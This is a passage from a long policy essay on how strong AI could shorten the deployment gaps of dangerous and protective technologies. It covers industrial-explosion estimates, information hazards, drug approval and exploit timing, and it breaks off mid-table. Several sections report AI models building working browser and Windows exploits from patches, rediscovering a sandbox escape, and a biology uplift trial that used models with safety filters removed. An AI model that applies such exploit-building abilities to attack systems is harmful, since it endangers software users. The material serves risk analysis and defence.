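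Narayanan's best reply is in his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* Factory owners had also hoped that electricity would be a drop-in replacement, but it disappointed them until they reorganised their factories around it, which the electricity companies could not do for them. He adds that reorganisation around AI has hardly begun even in software engineering, which adopted AI early. The unused thinking models are also hard for Patel to explain, because the capability existed and people didn't use it.

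Today's AI may spread slowly because it lacks some abilities, because institutions are slow, or both. The delay caused by missing abilities should largely disappear once AI has them, but much of the delay caused by institutions should remain. It is hard to tell from present-day evidence how much each cause contributes, because both are present now.

The two sides' statements from 2026 are closer together than their original essays were. Narayanan now defends his framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He and his colleagues wrote in November that human and organisational change would limit the pace more than AI capabilities would, but they also called for serious reform of institutions. In December 2025, Patel expected AGI within a decade or two, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*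 (2026) he said he expected superintelligence by 2030. He still thinks current models are less productive because they learn poorly.

Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of "decades" can't simply be applied to strong AI, because they were forecasting a world in which AI is advanced but not superintelligent and people supervise it closely. Their argument about limits outside the technology is more useful here, since improving an AI system's design does not give it a vote in a legislature. Byrnes and Patel give good reasons to expect delays from ignorance and lack of skill to shrink to weeks or months, but they say much less about delays from people who understand a technology and refuse it.

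### What the adoption data can show

According to the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026. If adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent, AI would spread from 10 to 90 per cent of firms in about 12 years, the same time catalytic converters took to spread through American cars. This estimate is fragile, because rounding in the two percentages alone could move it to anywhere between 9 and 16 years, and nobody knows the true ceiling.

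Counting firms also misses how much each one uses AI. Amodei said in his interview with Patel that Anthropic's revenue reached $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025, after growing about tenfold a year. Revenue can grow this fast while the number of firms using AI rises slowly, if existing customers spend far more. Comin and Mestieri found a similar split across countries between when a technology arrives and how intensively it is used. For a planner, the share of hospitals using AI is the more useful measure of whether AI could help most hospitals adopt a vaccine. Heavy use by a few firms is more relevant to how fast inventions will appear.

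Software is an example of what happens when users are willing and the law hardly interferes. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This is the company's own figure, and code is an input to a product rather than a result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. At the 180 per cent figure, each release took roughly twice as much coding activity as before.

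Patel could say that the models are not yet good enough at the work between writing code and releasing it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that writing code was never the bottleneck. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Willison (2026), they argued that if AI has not caused mass layoffs in a sector with so few regulatory barriers, most other professions are likely to be even better cushioned. The figures from Demirer and colleagues fit either account. A better test would be to give the same teams a much more capable model and keep their procedures the same. If releases then caught up with coding, missing capabilities would have been the main cause of the delay.

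### The spread of AI and the spread of what AI invents

Almost all of this evidence is about the spread of AI itself. An order of deployment mainly concerns other technologies that AI helps to invent, and these can spread much faster or slower than AI. For example, a patient can take an AI-designed drug from a doctor who has never used AI, while a firm that uses AI every day can still refuse to screen its DNA orders.

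Strong AI can remove a delay only where people use it, so the estimate depends on how widely AI has spread. If a few laboratories had strong AI but hospitals, ministries and small suppliers did not, inventions would arrive quickly while the people who have to adopt them would work at their old speed. The estimate of the protective gap should then stay close to the historical one. If every ministry and hospital had strong AI too, the delays from ignorance, lack of skill and planning would shrink for both inventors and adopters.

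The dangerous gap ends when the first misuser acts, so its length depends much less on how many firms use AI. A slow spread of AI through the economy could worsen the order of deployment by delaying protection while the most capable misuser goes ahead.

### Delays that depend on consent

Strong AI is least likely to remove the delays that come from waiting for people to agree to something. These include most of the delay from distrust, internal politics and law, and parts of the other delays, such as waiting for a hospital to decide to open its records or for workers to accept new jobs. These delays last because people choose to make the decisions themselves and take their time. They could also choose to decide faster, or let AI systems decide for them.

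The effect on a gap is easy to calculate if the delays follow one another:

Remaining gap = time spent waiting for consent + (all other time ÷ speed-up from AI)

The made-up gaps of 8 years for the dangerous technology and 6 years for the protective one gave a margin of plus 2 years. If consent accounts for 1 year of the dangerous gap and 3 years of the protective gap, and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the dangerous gap falls to 1.7 years and the protective gap to 3.3, so the margin becomes minus 1.6 years. Even infinitely fast AI could not bring the protective gap below 3 years. If the people whose consent is needed for the protective technology took 1 year instead of 3, the protective gap would fall to 1.3 years and the margin would be about plus 5 months.

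This is too generous to AI because it assumes AI speeds up factories and trials as much as paperwork. It can also mislead when delays overlap. If training the staff takes a year while the ministry spends two years deciding, faster training saves no time. Narayanan and Kapoor say they often find this pattern in today's workplaces, where AI speeds up steps that were not the bottleneck.

How much consent someone needs to use a dangerous technology depends on who they are. A company that wants to sell a risky product openly needs regulators, insurers and customers to agree, so much of its gap could survive strong AI. A terrorist group needs almost no agreement from outsiders. For each step in a gap, the planner should ask who could block it by refusing, and whether they would still refuse after a rival had agreed.

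## Estimating how long production would still take

Once people have agreed to use a technology, manufacturers still have to make enough of it. They may need to build plants and the machines that go in them, secure materials and power, and then spend years raising output. Strong AI could plan all of this well, but how much time it saves depends mainly on whether it can also do the physical work.

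### The industrial explosion

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse think production could eventually become much faster through an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. Until now, a country that kept adding machines eventually ran short of people to run them. They think that without this limit, industrial output could double every few years or even every few months, judging by how fast manufacturers can already produce factories and robots. Some living things copy themselves faster still, so peak doubling times might be days or weeks, though they don't claim to know. They expect a gradual start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

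Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes a more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He combines the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, with figures on each industry's buildings and equipment. He then calculates how fast all the industries could expand together if robots did the work and all output went into more capacity. He finds that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment, since extra factories are no use without workers to staff them. The robots would be so cheap that one costing $30,000 and replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

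Binder assumes no new technology. He also wrote a longer series on the subject, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* cites several other estimates close to his, including a separate 2025 paper by Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought, which published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper. All of these estimates assume full automation, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder lets production methods change, but only to ones that exist now or that industry used in the past. A mine run by robots needs no offices or driver's cabs. A 1947 steel mill, with many workers and little machinery, would suit an economy with cheap robot labour better than a modern mill does. With these changes, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Some of the inputs are guesses. For example, the AI model Claude estimated how far firms could cut the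 cost of each kind of equipment, and Binder says no empirical figures support those estimates. He also assumes that AI removes all regulatory time, so a planner who means to use permits as a brake has to add that time back.

### From doublings to years

The time needed to scale up production is

Scale-up time = doubling time × log₂(increase in output)

A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

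| Doubling time | Basis | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Binder, with half of output reinvested | 16.7 years |
| 1 year | Binder, with all output reinvested | 10 years |
| 4 to 8 months | *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* | 3.3 to 6.7 years |
| 2 months | Illustration of doubling in "months" | 1.7 years |

For most protective equipment, coverage depends on how many units are in place, not on how many are made each year. Suppose a country needs a billion protective lamps and its factories make a million a year. Making a billion would take about 9.4 years if output doubled every year, and about two years if it doubled every two months. The faster case takes about twelve doublings instead of 9.4 because each level of output lasts for less time.

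Construction delays make very short doubling times hard to reach. Binder illustrates this with a simple one-industry economy that reinvests everything it makes. If a is its yearly growth rate without any delay, and L is the number of years before new capacity comes into use, the actual growth rate g is given by

g = a × e^(−gL)

When a is 1, output doubles in 8.3 months without a delay and in 11.8 months with a half-year delay. When a is 10, output doubles in 25 days without the delay and in just over three months with it. With the delay, machines that are ten times as productive therefore speed up growth less than fourfold. In an economy that doubled every two months, output would grow eightfold in the six months it took to build a plant.

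Power also limits how fast production can grow. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, switching from fossil fuels to today's solar panels would cut the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, lengthening the doubling time from about 7 months to about 17. Binder thinks engineers could eventually do much better with thin panels meant to last one year instead of 25. He calculates that such a power system could double in ten days to a month. This estimate covers energy alone, and he accepts that robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, might limit growth more.

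### The first doubling

These doubling times all assume an economy already organised for growth. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few machines that make other machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the shift to a growth-oriented economy industry by industry. Machinery and metals could double in months because they start small, but power generation would take longer because it is already a large part of the economy and expensive to expand. If people invest half of all output and new capacity takes six months to come into use, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Scrapping offices and shops for materials would save a few months at most.

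Binder's model assumes that robots can do every job from the first day and that investors start building straight away. In practice, both would probably take time. But the economy may already have moved towards automation by the time AI can run all of it, which would shorten the first doubling.

Production of a single good can grow much faster than the economy as long as it needs only a small share of the economy's resources. This is true of most protective technologies, so the best comparisons are with past scale-ups of particular goods. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière 2026, Epoch AI) collects several. During the Second World War, American output of synthetic rubber grew more than fourfold a year, but even with massive government funding, building the industry from almost nothing took four years.

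Denain and Rivière also estimate how fast ordinary engineers and managers could increase robot production without strong AI or help from robots. A new factory takes six to nine months at best in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although refitting an American car plant can take as little as six months. They imagine that robots suddenly become useful enough to create enormous demand at the end of 2027, when factories would be making about 200,000 humanoid robots a year. They think it's plausible that production would reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030. That is a doubling every six to eight months, including the time to build factories.

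Precision reducers, the gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, are the component most likely to limit humanoid robot production. At current output, the world's reducer factories could supply at most about 500,000 humanoids a year, and only if nobody else bought any reducers. Cameras and batteries are much less of a problem because other industries already use them in huge numbers. A planner can estimate how long a protective technology would take to produce in the same way, by finding its scarcest component and asking how fast its makers could expand.

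### Physics, capital and permission

Some delays come from physical processes, and money can't remove them. Others end when someone builds more capacity, or when an official or owner gives permission. Published delivery times combine these kinds of delay. According to Binder, manufacturers need about three months to make a large power transformer, but customers wait several years because so many orders are ahead of theirs.

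| What people are waiting for | Physics | Capital | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factory | Concrete and furnace linings have to cure | Builders and machinery | Planning and environmental permits |
| Advanced chip plant | About 90 days to process a wafer; yields improve only with practice | Specialised tools and suppliers | Permits and export licences |
| Biological medicine | 30 to 60 days to grow cells | Culture vessels and filling lines | Drug approval |
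| Grid connection | Very little | Transformers and power lines | Network studies and permits for new lines |

Physical limits explain only a small part of many delays. Builders finished Tesla's factory in Shanghai in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. Concrete sets at much the same speed everywhere, so most of the difference has to come from money, organisation and permission. The queues to connect new plants to the grid also have causes beyond physical limits. Robots could make more transformers, but landowners could still object to a power line.

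The shortage of memory chips in 2026 is mostly a capital delay. AI companies have plenty of money to spend on chips, but chip plants are slow to build, and engineers then need more time to tune the process until enough of the chips work. The chief executive of SK Hynix, one of the largest memory chip makers, expects the shortage to last through 2030.

People disagree over whether chips would hold back the industrial explosion. In the comments on Part 1 of Binder's series, one reader argued that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck because the industry is so complex and its lead times are so long. Binder replied that chips are too small a share of the equipment the economy needs, and that larger investments could make up for the lead times, though he hadn't looked at the question in detail. Another commenter suggested that older kinds of chip would be much easier to scale up. The shortage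 supports the first reader's view about the early years, but it is weak evidence about a later period when robots could build the plants. Either way, a protective device that can use older chips would be less exposed to this delay.

The economists Jones and Tonetti have a broader reason to expect slower growth. They treat the tasks that machines still can't do as weak links, which hold back total output even after machines have taken over the rest. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is persuasive for packing boxes but much less so for a safety inspection that only a few licensed people may carry out, since freeing millions of factory workers does not produce more inspectors.

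Binder thinks regulation would slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere and the profits would be enormous. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed him about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview, commented that Binder's work shows an explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, so a planner should treat one doubling a year as possible but not rely on it to produce a protective technology on time.

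Amodei listed more general limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that even a very intelligent AI would have to wait for cells, animals and machines, which work at their own speeds. It would lack data in some fields, and some systems would be too complex to predict. Human laws and habits would also constrain it, as would the laws of physics. He expected AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, but not around the laws of physics. A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone could be confident that most of the limits would hold, given how much thought AI could devote to getting around them.

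The list is one executive's view, and it is more useful for spotting a forgotten delay than for estimating how long a delay will last. Amodei emphasizes the human limits in his later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

### Bulky and compact technologies

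With production counted separately, the estimate of the remaining gap becomes

Remaining gap = time spent waiting for consent + (thinking and learning time ÷ speed-up from AI) + production time

Production time is close to zero for something that people can make in small amounts or on equipment they already own, but it could be most of the gap for something that has to go into every building.

Defending against an engineered disease could require much more production than attacking with one. A pathogen multiplies on its own after release, so an attacker does not need a large factory. The defences that MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend include stockpiles of protective equipment and far-UVC lamps, which disinfect indoor air with ultraviolet light. Workers would have to install the lamps in a great many rooms to protect a whole population.

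Drones are a less extreme case. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one lethal, insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. Building that many would still take a lot of manufacturing, since Denain and Rivière put world production of all drones at about 16 million in 2025. But the first harmful use might need only thousands, and Ukraine's drone makers started in small workshops before their output passed 2 million a year. Defenders would need equipment everywhere someone might attack, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a swarm currently costs much less than protection against it.

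Suppose researchers invent a dangerous technology and the protection against it on the same day. The dangerous technology takes 18 months to deploy and needs no new production. The protection needs a year to obtain consent and then a thousandfold increase in output. If output doubles every year, the protection takes 11 years to deploy, 9.5 years longer than the danger. If output doubles every two months, the protection takes about 2.7 years, which is still about 14 months longer than the danger.

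Faster production therefore helps the protective side in this example, but can't make the margin positive. The order of deployment is most at risk when AI can already invent dangerous technologies but robots can't yet build much. That period could last for years, because AI can speed up research before anyone has built the robots, and energy output might then take another four years to double.

Some dangers, like some protections, require a lot of physical production. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a much larger industrial base could support much larger nuclear arsenals. A state that wanted a thousand times as many warheads would need new plants and a great deal of material, so for now building them would take a long time. An industrial explosion would shorten that time, as well as the time needed to produce those protections.

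## Identifying technologies that are dangerous once known

A few technologies need almost no agreement, training or factories, so anyone who learns the method can use it almost immediately. A planner has to recognise these technologies early, because knowledge of the method is the only thing a planner can control.

### Information hazards and "easy nukes"

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The forum summary *Types of information hazards* lists his subtypes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. Cutting the details from a paper can reduce a data hazard,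 but it does little about an idea hazard if the abstract reveals the idea. A public dispute over the cuts can also create an attention hazard.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, physics turns out differently and anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials. Real bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to get, but physicists could not have known this before they did the research. Bostrom thinks a world with easy nukes would almost certainly be devastated unless it had far stronger policing and global governance than any society has had. In an Aeon essay version of the paper, *None of our technologies has managed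 to destroy humanity yet*, he and Matthew van der Merwe leave open whether the urn contains a black ball, but say it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely extreme cases leads to bad policy. These are good reasons not to treat the easy nukes thought experiment as a forecast. But a planner can use it without believing that a black ball exists, because it shows how much safety can depend on one scarce ingredient.

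### A sorting test

For each dangerous technology on the list, the planner can ask what skill, material, equipment and time a user would still need after the method is published. If the user would need almost nothing more, the deployment gap is close to zero.

The planner should base the answer on the actor who could cause harm soonest, who may already have a laboratory or a team of programmers. The planner should then repeat the question, assuming that strong AI supplies any skill that does not need trained hands. Some technologies have a comfortable gap today only because experts are scarce, and strong AI would remove it.

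| What a user still needs | Software flaw | Engineered pathogen | Nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Expertise that AI increasingly supplies | Hands-on laboratory practice | Specialised engineering |
| Material | None | Biological supplies | Enriched uranium or plutonium |
| Equipment | A computer | A laboratory | Industrial plants |
| Time | Hours to days | Uncertain, and shorter for trained biologists | Usually years |

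If a dangerous technology has no gap, the harm can begin as soon as a hostile user learns or rediscovers the method. If researchers invent the protection on the same day, the formula for the margin becomes

Margin = time the dangerous method stays secret − protective gap

### Software flaws

A flaw in widely used software is the clearest case of something that becomes dangerous almost as soon as it is known. An attacker needs an exploit, a working way to attack through the flaw, while defenders need a patch that repairs it and must then install that patch on every affected machine.

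The security firm Mandiant estimates the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation. According to Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026), the average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 7 days in Mandiant's 2026 report, meaning that attackers, on average, started before a patch was available. Suzu Labs, which sells security services, concludes that exploitation before a patch is now routine. The average alone does not prove that, since a few flaws that attackers had used secretly for months could pull it below zero.

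Rapid7, another security firm, measures how long after publication a flaw appears on the US government's list of exploited flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that the median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. The list leaves out flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, and officials may add a flaw some time after the first attack.

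Defenders patch flaws more slowly than attackers exploit them. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* summarises the 2026 edition of Verizon's annual report on data breaches, to which Tenable contributed data. The median time to patch was longer than the previous year's 32 days, and exploited flaws were the most common way in for attackers, at 31 per cent of breaches. If attackers take 5 days and defenders at least 32, the margin is minus 27 days or worse. This is a rough estimate, because the two medians come from different sets of flaws. It also understates the problem, because half of the repairs are still unfinished at the median date.

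A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. Turning a patch into an attack used to take scarce expertise, but Anthropic finds that AI has largely removed this bottleneck. Its model Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. It also built 8 full attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, for which the source code isn't public.

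The research organisation Epoch AI tested an even earlier stage, when developers have published a fix but users have not yet received it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The attacks took 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to the Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), and let a web page read files on a visitor's computer. The same approach failed on Chrome after about $100,000 of attempts, so some software still has a gap between a published fix and a working attack.

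These figures are a partial answer to Hanson. They are a data series showing that attackers are getting faster, but not that each attack does more damage.

### Biology and hands-on skill

In biology, instructions may not be enough, because laboratory work depends on techniques that people usually learn by practice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could make up for a lack of practice. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was a harmless one used in gene therapy.

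Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. However, AI seems to have helped with some of the work. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, and they took about six days less. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

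So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

The models also date from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of the study. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Later models may make fewer mistakes in choosing materials, one of the main problems in the study, and other tools might guide a novice's hands or automate some of the work.

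The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, which makes the remaining gap look smaller than it is. But the study also overstates the gap, because its participants were novices and the dangerous gap depends on the most capable person willing to cause harm. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can make better use of AI, since they notice its errors and know what to ask next. Even among the 153 novices, nine completed the core tasks within two months, counting both those who had AI and those who did not. The need for hands-on skill would therefore delay most people who tried to misuse biology, but a planner cannot count on it to delay all of them.

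### Nuclear weapons and scarce material

Knowledge has never been enough to make a nuclear weapon. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in about three years. Yet few countries have built a bomb, mainly because enriched uranium and plutonium are difficult to make and governments guard them closely.

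This could change if someone invented a much easier way to produce the material. Publishing that invention would move the real world closer to easy nukes, even though the invention itself would not be a weapon. A planner should therefore repeat the sorting test whenever a new technology makes the scarcest requirement of an old one easier to meet.

### Attempts to withhold knowledge

The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. In early 1939, after the discovery of fission, he urged other physicists not to publish measurements that would show whether uranium could sustain one. His appeal failed within weeks because it needed every group to comply. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its measurements that March and April, and the American groups then published theirs.

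Szilard had more success in 1940, when Fermi agreed to withhold results showing that graphite was promising for a reactor and American journals began holding back papers on fission. German physicists made their own measurements of graphite, got a misleading result and relied on heavy water, although historians dispute how much this slowed them. In 1942, however, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from American journals and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. The United States published an official account of the project in August 1945, but Soviet spies had already learned much of it.

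In 1979, the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Howard Morland, a journalist without security clearance, had pieced the article together from interviews and unclassified sources. A judge blocked publication in March, but the government dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. By suing, the government had delayed publication by about six months, but it had also shown everyone that the article was worth reading.

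The next big dispute was over H5N1 bird flu. In 2011, two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a US advisory board asked them to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Others argued that health officials needed the results to watch for dangerous strains. Nobody had a workable way to give the details only to people who needed them, and in March 2012 the board accepted revised versions of the papers, which were published in May and June. Fouchier had already described his main finding at a conference in September 2011, so the idea was public before the argument over the data began.

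These cases suggest that secrecy lasts longest when only a few people could make the discovery, and they know one another and are willing to cooperate, but even then it ends once someone else does the same work.

### Rediscovery by another AI model

If an AI system finds a dangerous method, its developer can delete the answer, but another system of similar ability may find it again. In the Firefox test, each of the six attacks relied on an unpublished flaw to escape the browser's protective sandbox, and according to the Russian report, GLM-5.3 rediscovered it every time. All of these runs used one model, so they are weak evidence that a different model would find the same flaw, but they suggest that some discoveries depend little on luck.

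The lag of open models behind closed ones gives a rough bound on how long a developer could keep such a discovery secret. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, where the developer can refuse requests and watch for misuse. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, its safeguards are easy to remove, and nobody can recall the copies. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders.

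If secrecy lasts 4 to 7 months, a software repair that takes two months to reach its users would arrive 2 to 5 months before the secrecy ends. A vaccine that takes three years would arrive 29 to 32 months after it ends. Short secrecy therefore helps with protections that people can deploy quickly, but is almost no help with slow ones.

The real period could be longer than the measured lag. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it is plausibly as good as the closed one, and a stricter comparison raises the lag from four months to six. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. The analysis *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Closed developers do not always release their strongest models, so a discovery might come from a system the public has not seen.

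The two institutes' comparisons with the newest models also suggest that catching up could take longer. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, thought the open model GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about another Chinese model. AISI had warned that the lag it measured could not predict how soon open models would match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

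An open model soon came close to Mythos Preview on one test. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3, released in August, built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic, which competes with the maker of GLM-5.3, ran the comparison. A broader measure from Epoch AI in October put the model 6 to 7 months behind.

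Secrecy could also end much sooner than these figures suggest. A rival company with a closed model might make the same discovery the following week, or an employee might leak it. Someone who hears only that a method exists knows what to ask a model to look for. AISI also says its figures cannot support conclusions about other abilities, so a planner should be especially careful about applying a 4-to-7-month lag to biology.

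### What is left to control

Developers can tell defenders first. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed Firefox bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). This protects them less now that a model can work out the flaw from the fixed code. Epoch AI therefore recommends shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

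AI developers can give defenders a head start too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks while selected security partners used it. Two weeks is less than half the 32 days that organisations had been taking to patch. It might be enough for a browser that updates itself, but not for a hospital device that an engineer has to update in person.

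Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is more optimistic. It argues that defenders, who previously hoped only to make attacks too expensive for most people, can now win decisively. This is plausible for a well-funded browser whose developers can search all of its code with the best models, but much less so for old software that nobody maintains. Telling defenders first achieves little when they can't do anything in time.

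Another option is to limit what people can ask AI systems to find. A laboratory could let people use its models to find software flaws, which someone can repair, but not to find new ways to cause harm that nobody could defend against. This limit is hard to apply to research with several uses, since a well-meant search for a treatment might turn up something dangerous. A detailed public list of forbidden questions would be an attention hazard. The limit also works only on models that their developers control, so it can't stop a determined user once open models are capable enough.

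The remaining choice is not to pursue the invention. In December 2024, 38 scientists called for this in *Science* for mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. They feared that mirror bacteria could evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread without natural predators. They asked researchers not to try to make such bacteria, and funders not to fund attempts, unless strong evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. They did not oppose work on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as medicines.

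Mirror life is a promising case for restraint because the world would lose little by giving it up and nobody is close to making it. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, which would leave at least eight years from 2026. Their call is not binding, and by making it they told the world about the danger. They judged this worthwhile because the work was still difficult and few enough people could do it that they might be persuaded not to. If AI sped up all the remaining work tenfold, eight years would become less than ten months. Much of the work has to happen in a laboratory, so the real speed-up would probably be smaller, but many more people might by then be able to attempt it.

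## Using drug approval and reactor licensing as brakes

Where a technology has a deployment gap, governments can sometimes lengthen it. Drug approval and reactor licensing are two of the strictest ways they already do this. A company that wants to sell a medicine or run a reactor must first persuade a regulator that it is safe enough, and has to wait until the regulator is convinced. By contrast, a company can usually sell a new kind of chair without asking anyone, and the government steps in only if the chair turns out to be dangerous.

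Existing drug approval and reactor licensing systems look like they could slow the deployment of dangerous technologies. Whether they would depends on how long approval would still take with strong AI, and on whether the people most likely to cause harm would apply for it.

### The steps of drug approval

In the United States, a company first tests a possible drug in cells and animals. It then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug in people, and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. Phase 1 trials look for a safe dose in a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands. If the results are good, the company applies for approval. After approval, the FDA can still demand more studies,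 add warnings or take the drug off the market.

Paul and colleagues (2010), in *How to Improve R&D Productivity*, estimated how long each step takes from the records of large drug companies.

| Step | Typical time | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and improving a molecule | 4.5 years | 51% |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 years | 54% |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 years | 34% |
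| Phase 3 | 2.5 years | 70% |
| Application and review | 1.5 years | 91% |

Developing a drug takes 13.5 years, and about 12 per cent of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market. If the invention date is the day the molecule first exists, the last nine of those years are part of the deployment gap.

Officials spend only a small part of those nine years reading applications. A standard review takes 10 to 12 months, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026). Most of the delay comes from companies producing the evidence the FDA demands. Deciding instantly would therefore save about a year, while accepting weaker evidence could save several.

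Some drugs need further clearance after FDA approval. Compass Pathways has applied to sell psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, as a treatment for depression. Even if the FDA approves it, the Drug Enforcement Administration and individual states would have to move the drug out of the most restricted legal class before anyone could sell it. Requiring clearance from several authorities in a row makes a stronger brake, because any one of them can cause a delay, but it can also delay a protective technology.

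### What AI could shorten

A clinical trial takes years because researchers have to prepare it, recruit patients, wait for their bodies to respond, and go through official review. If doctors need to know how patients are doing after two years, they have to wait two years after the last patient joins, no matter how intelligent AI becomes.

Some waiting that looks biological is really statistical. In a vaccine trial, researchers often wait until enough participants have caught the disease to compare the vaccinated with the rest. The wait is roughly

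Waiting time = cases needed ÷ (participants × yearly infection rate)

If a trial needs 150 cases of a disease that 1 per cent of participants catch each year, it will get them in three years with 5,000 participants or in six months with 30,000. Money and good organisation can shorten this kind of wait, but not the wait for a side effect that takes two years to develop.

The made-up example below follows one large late-stage trial with a two-year outcome.

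| Part of the work | Now | With strong AI |
|---|---|---|
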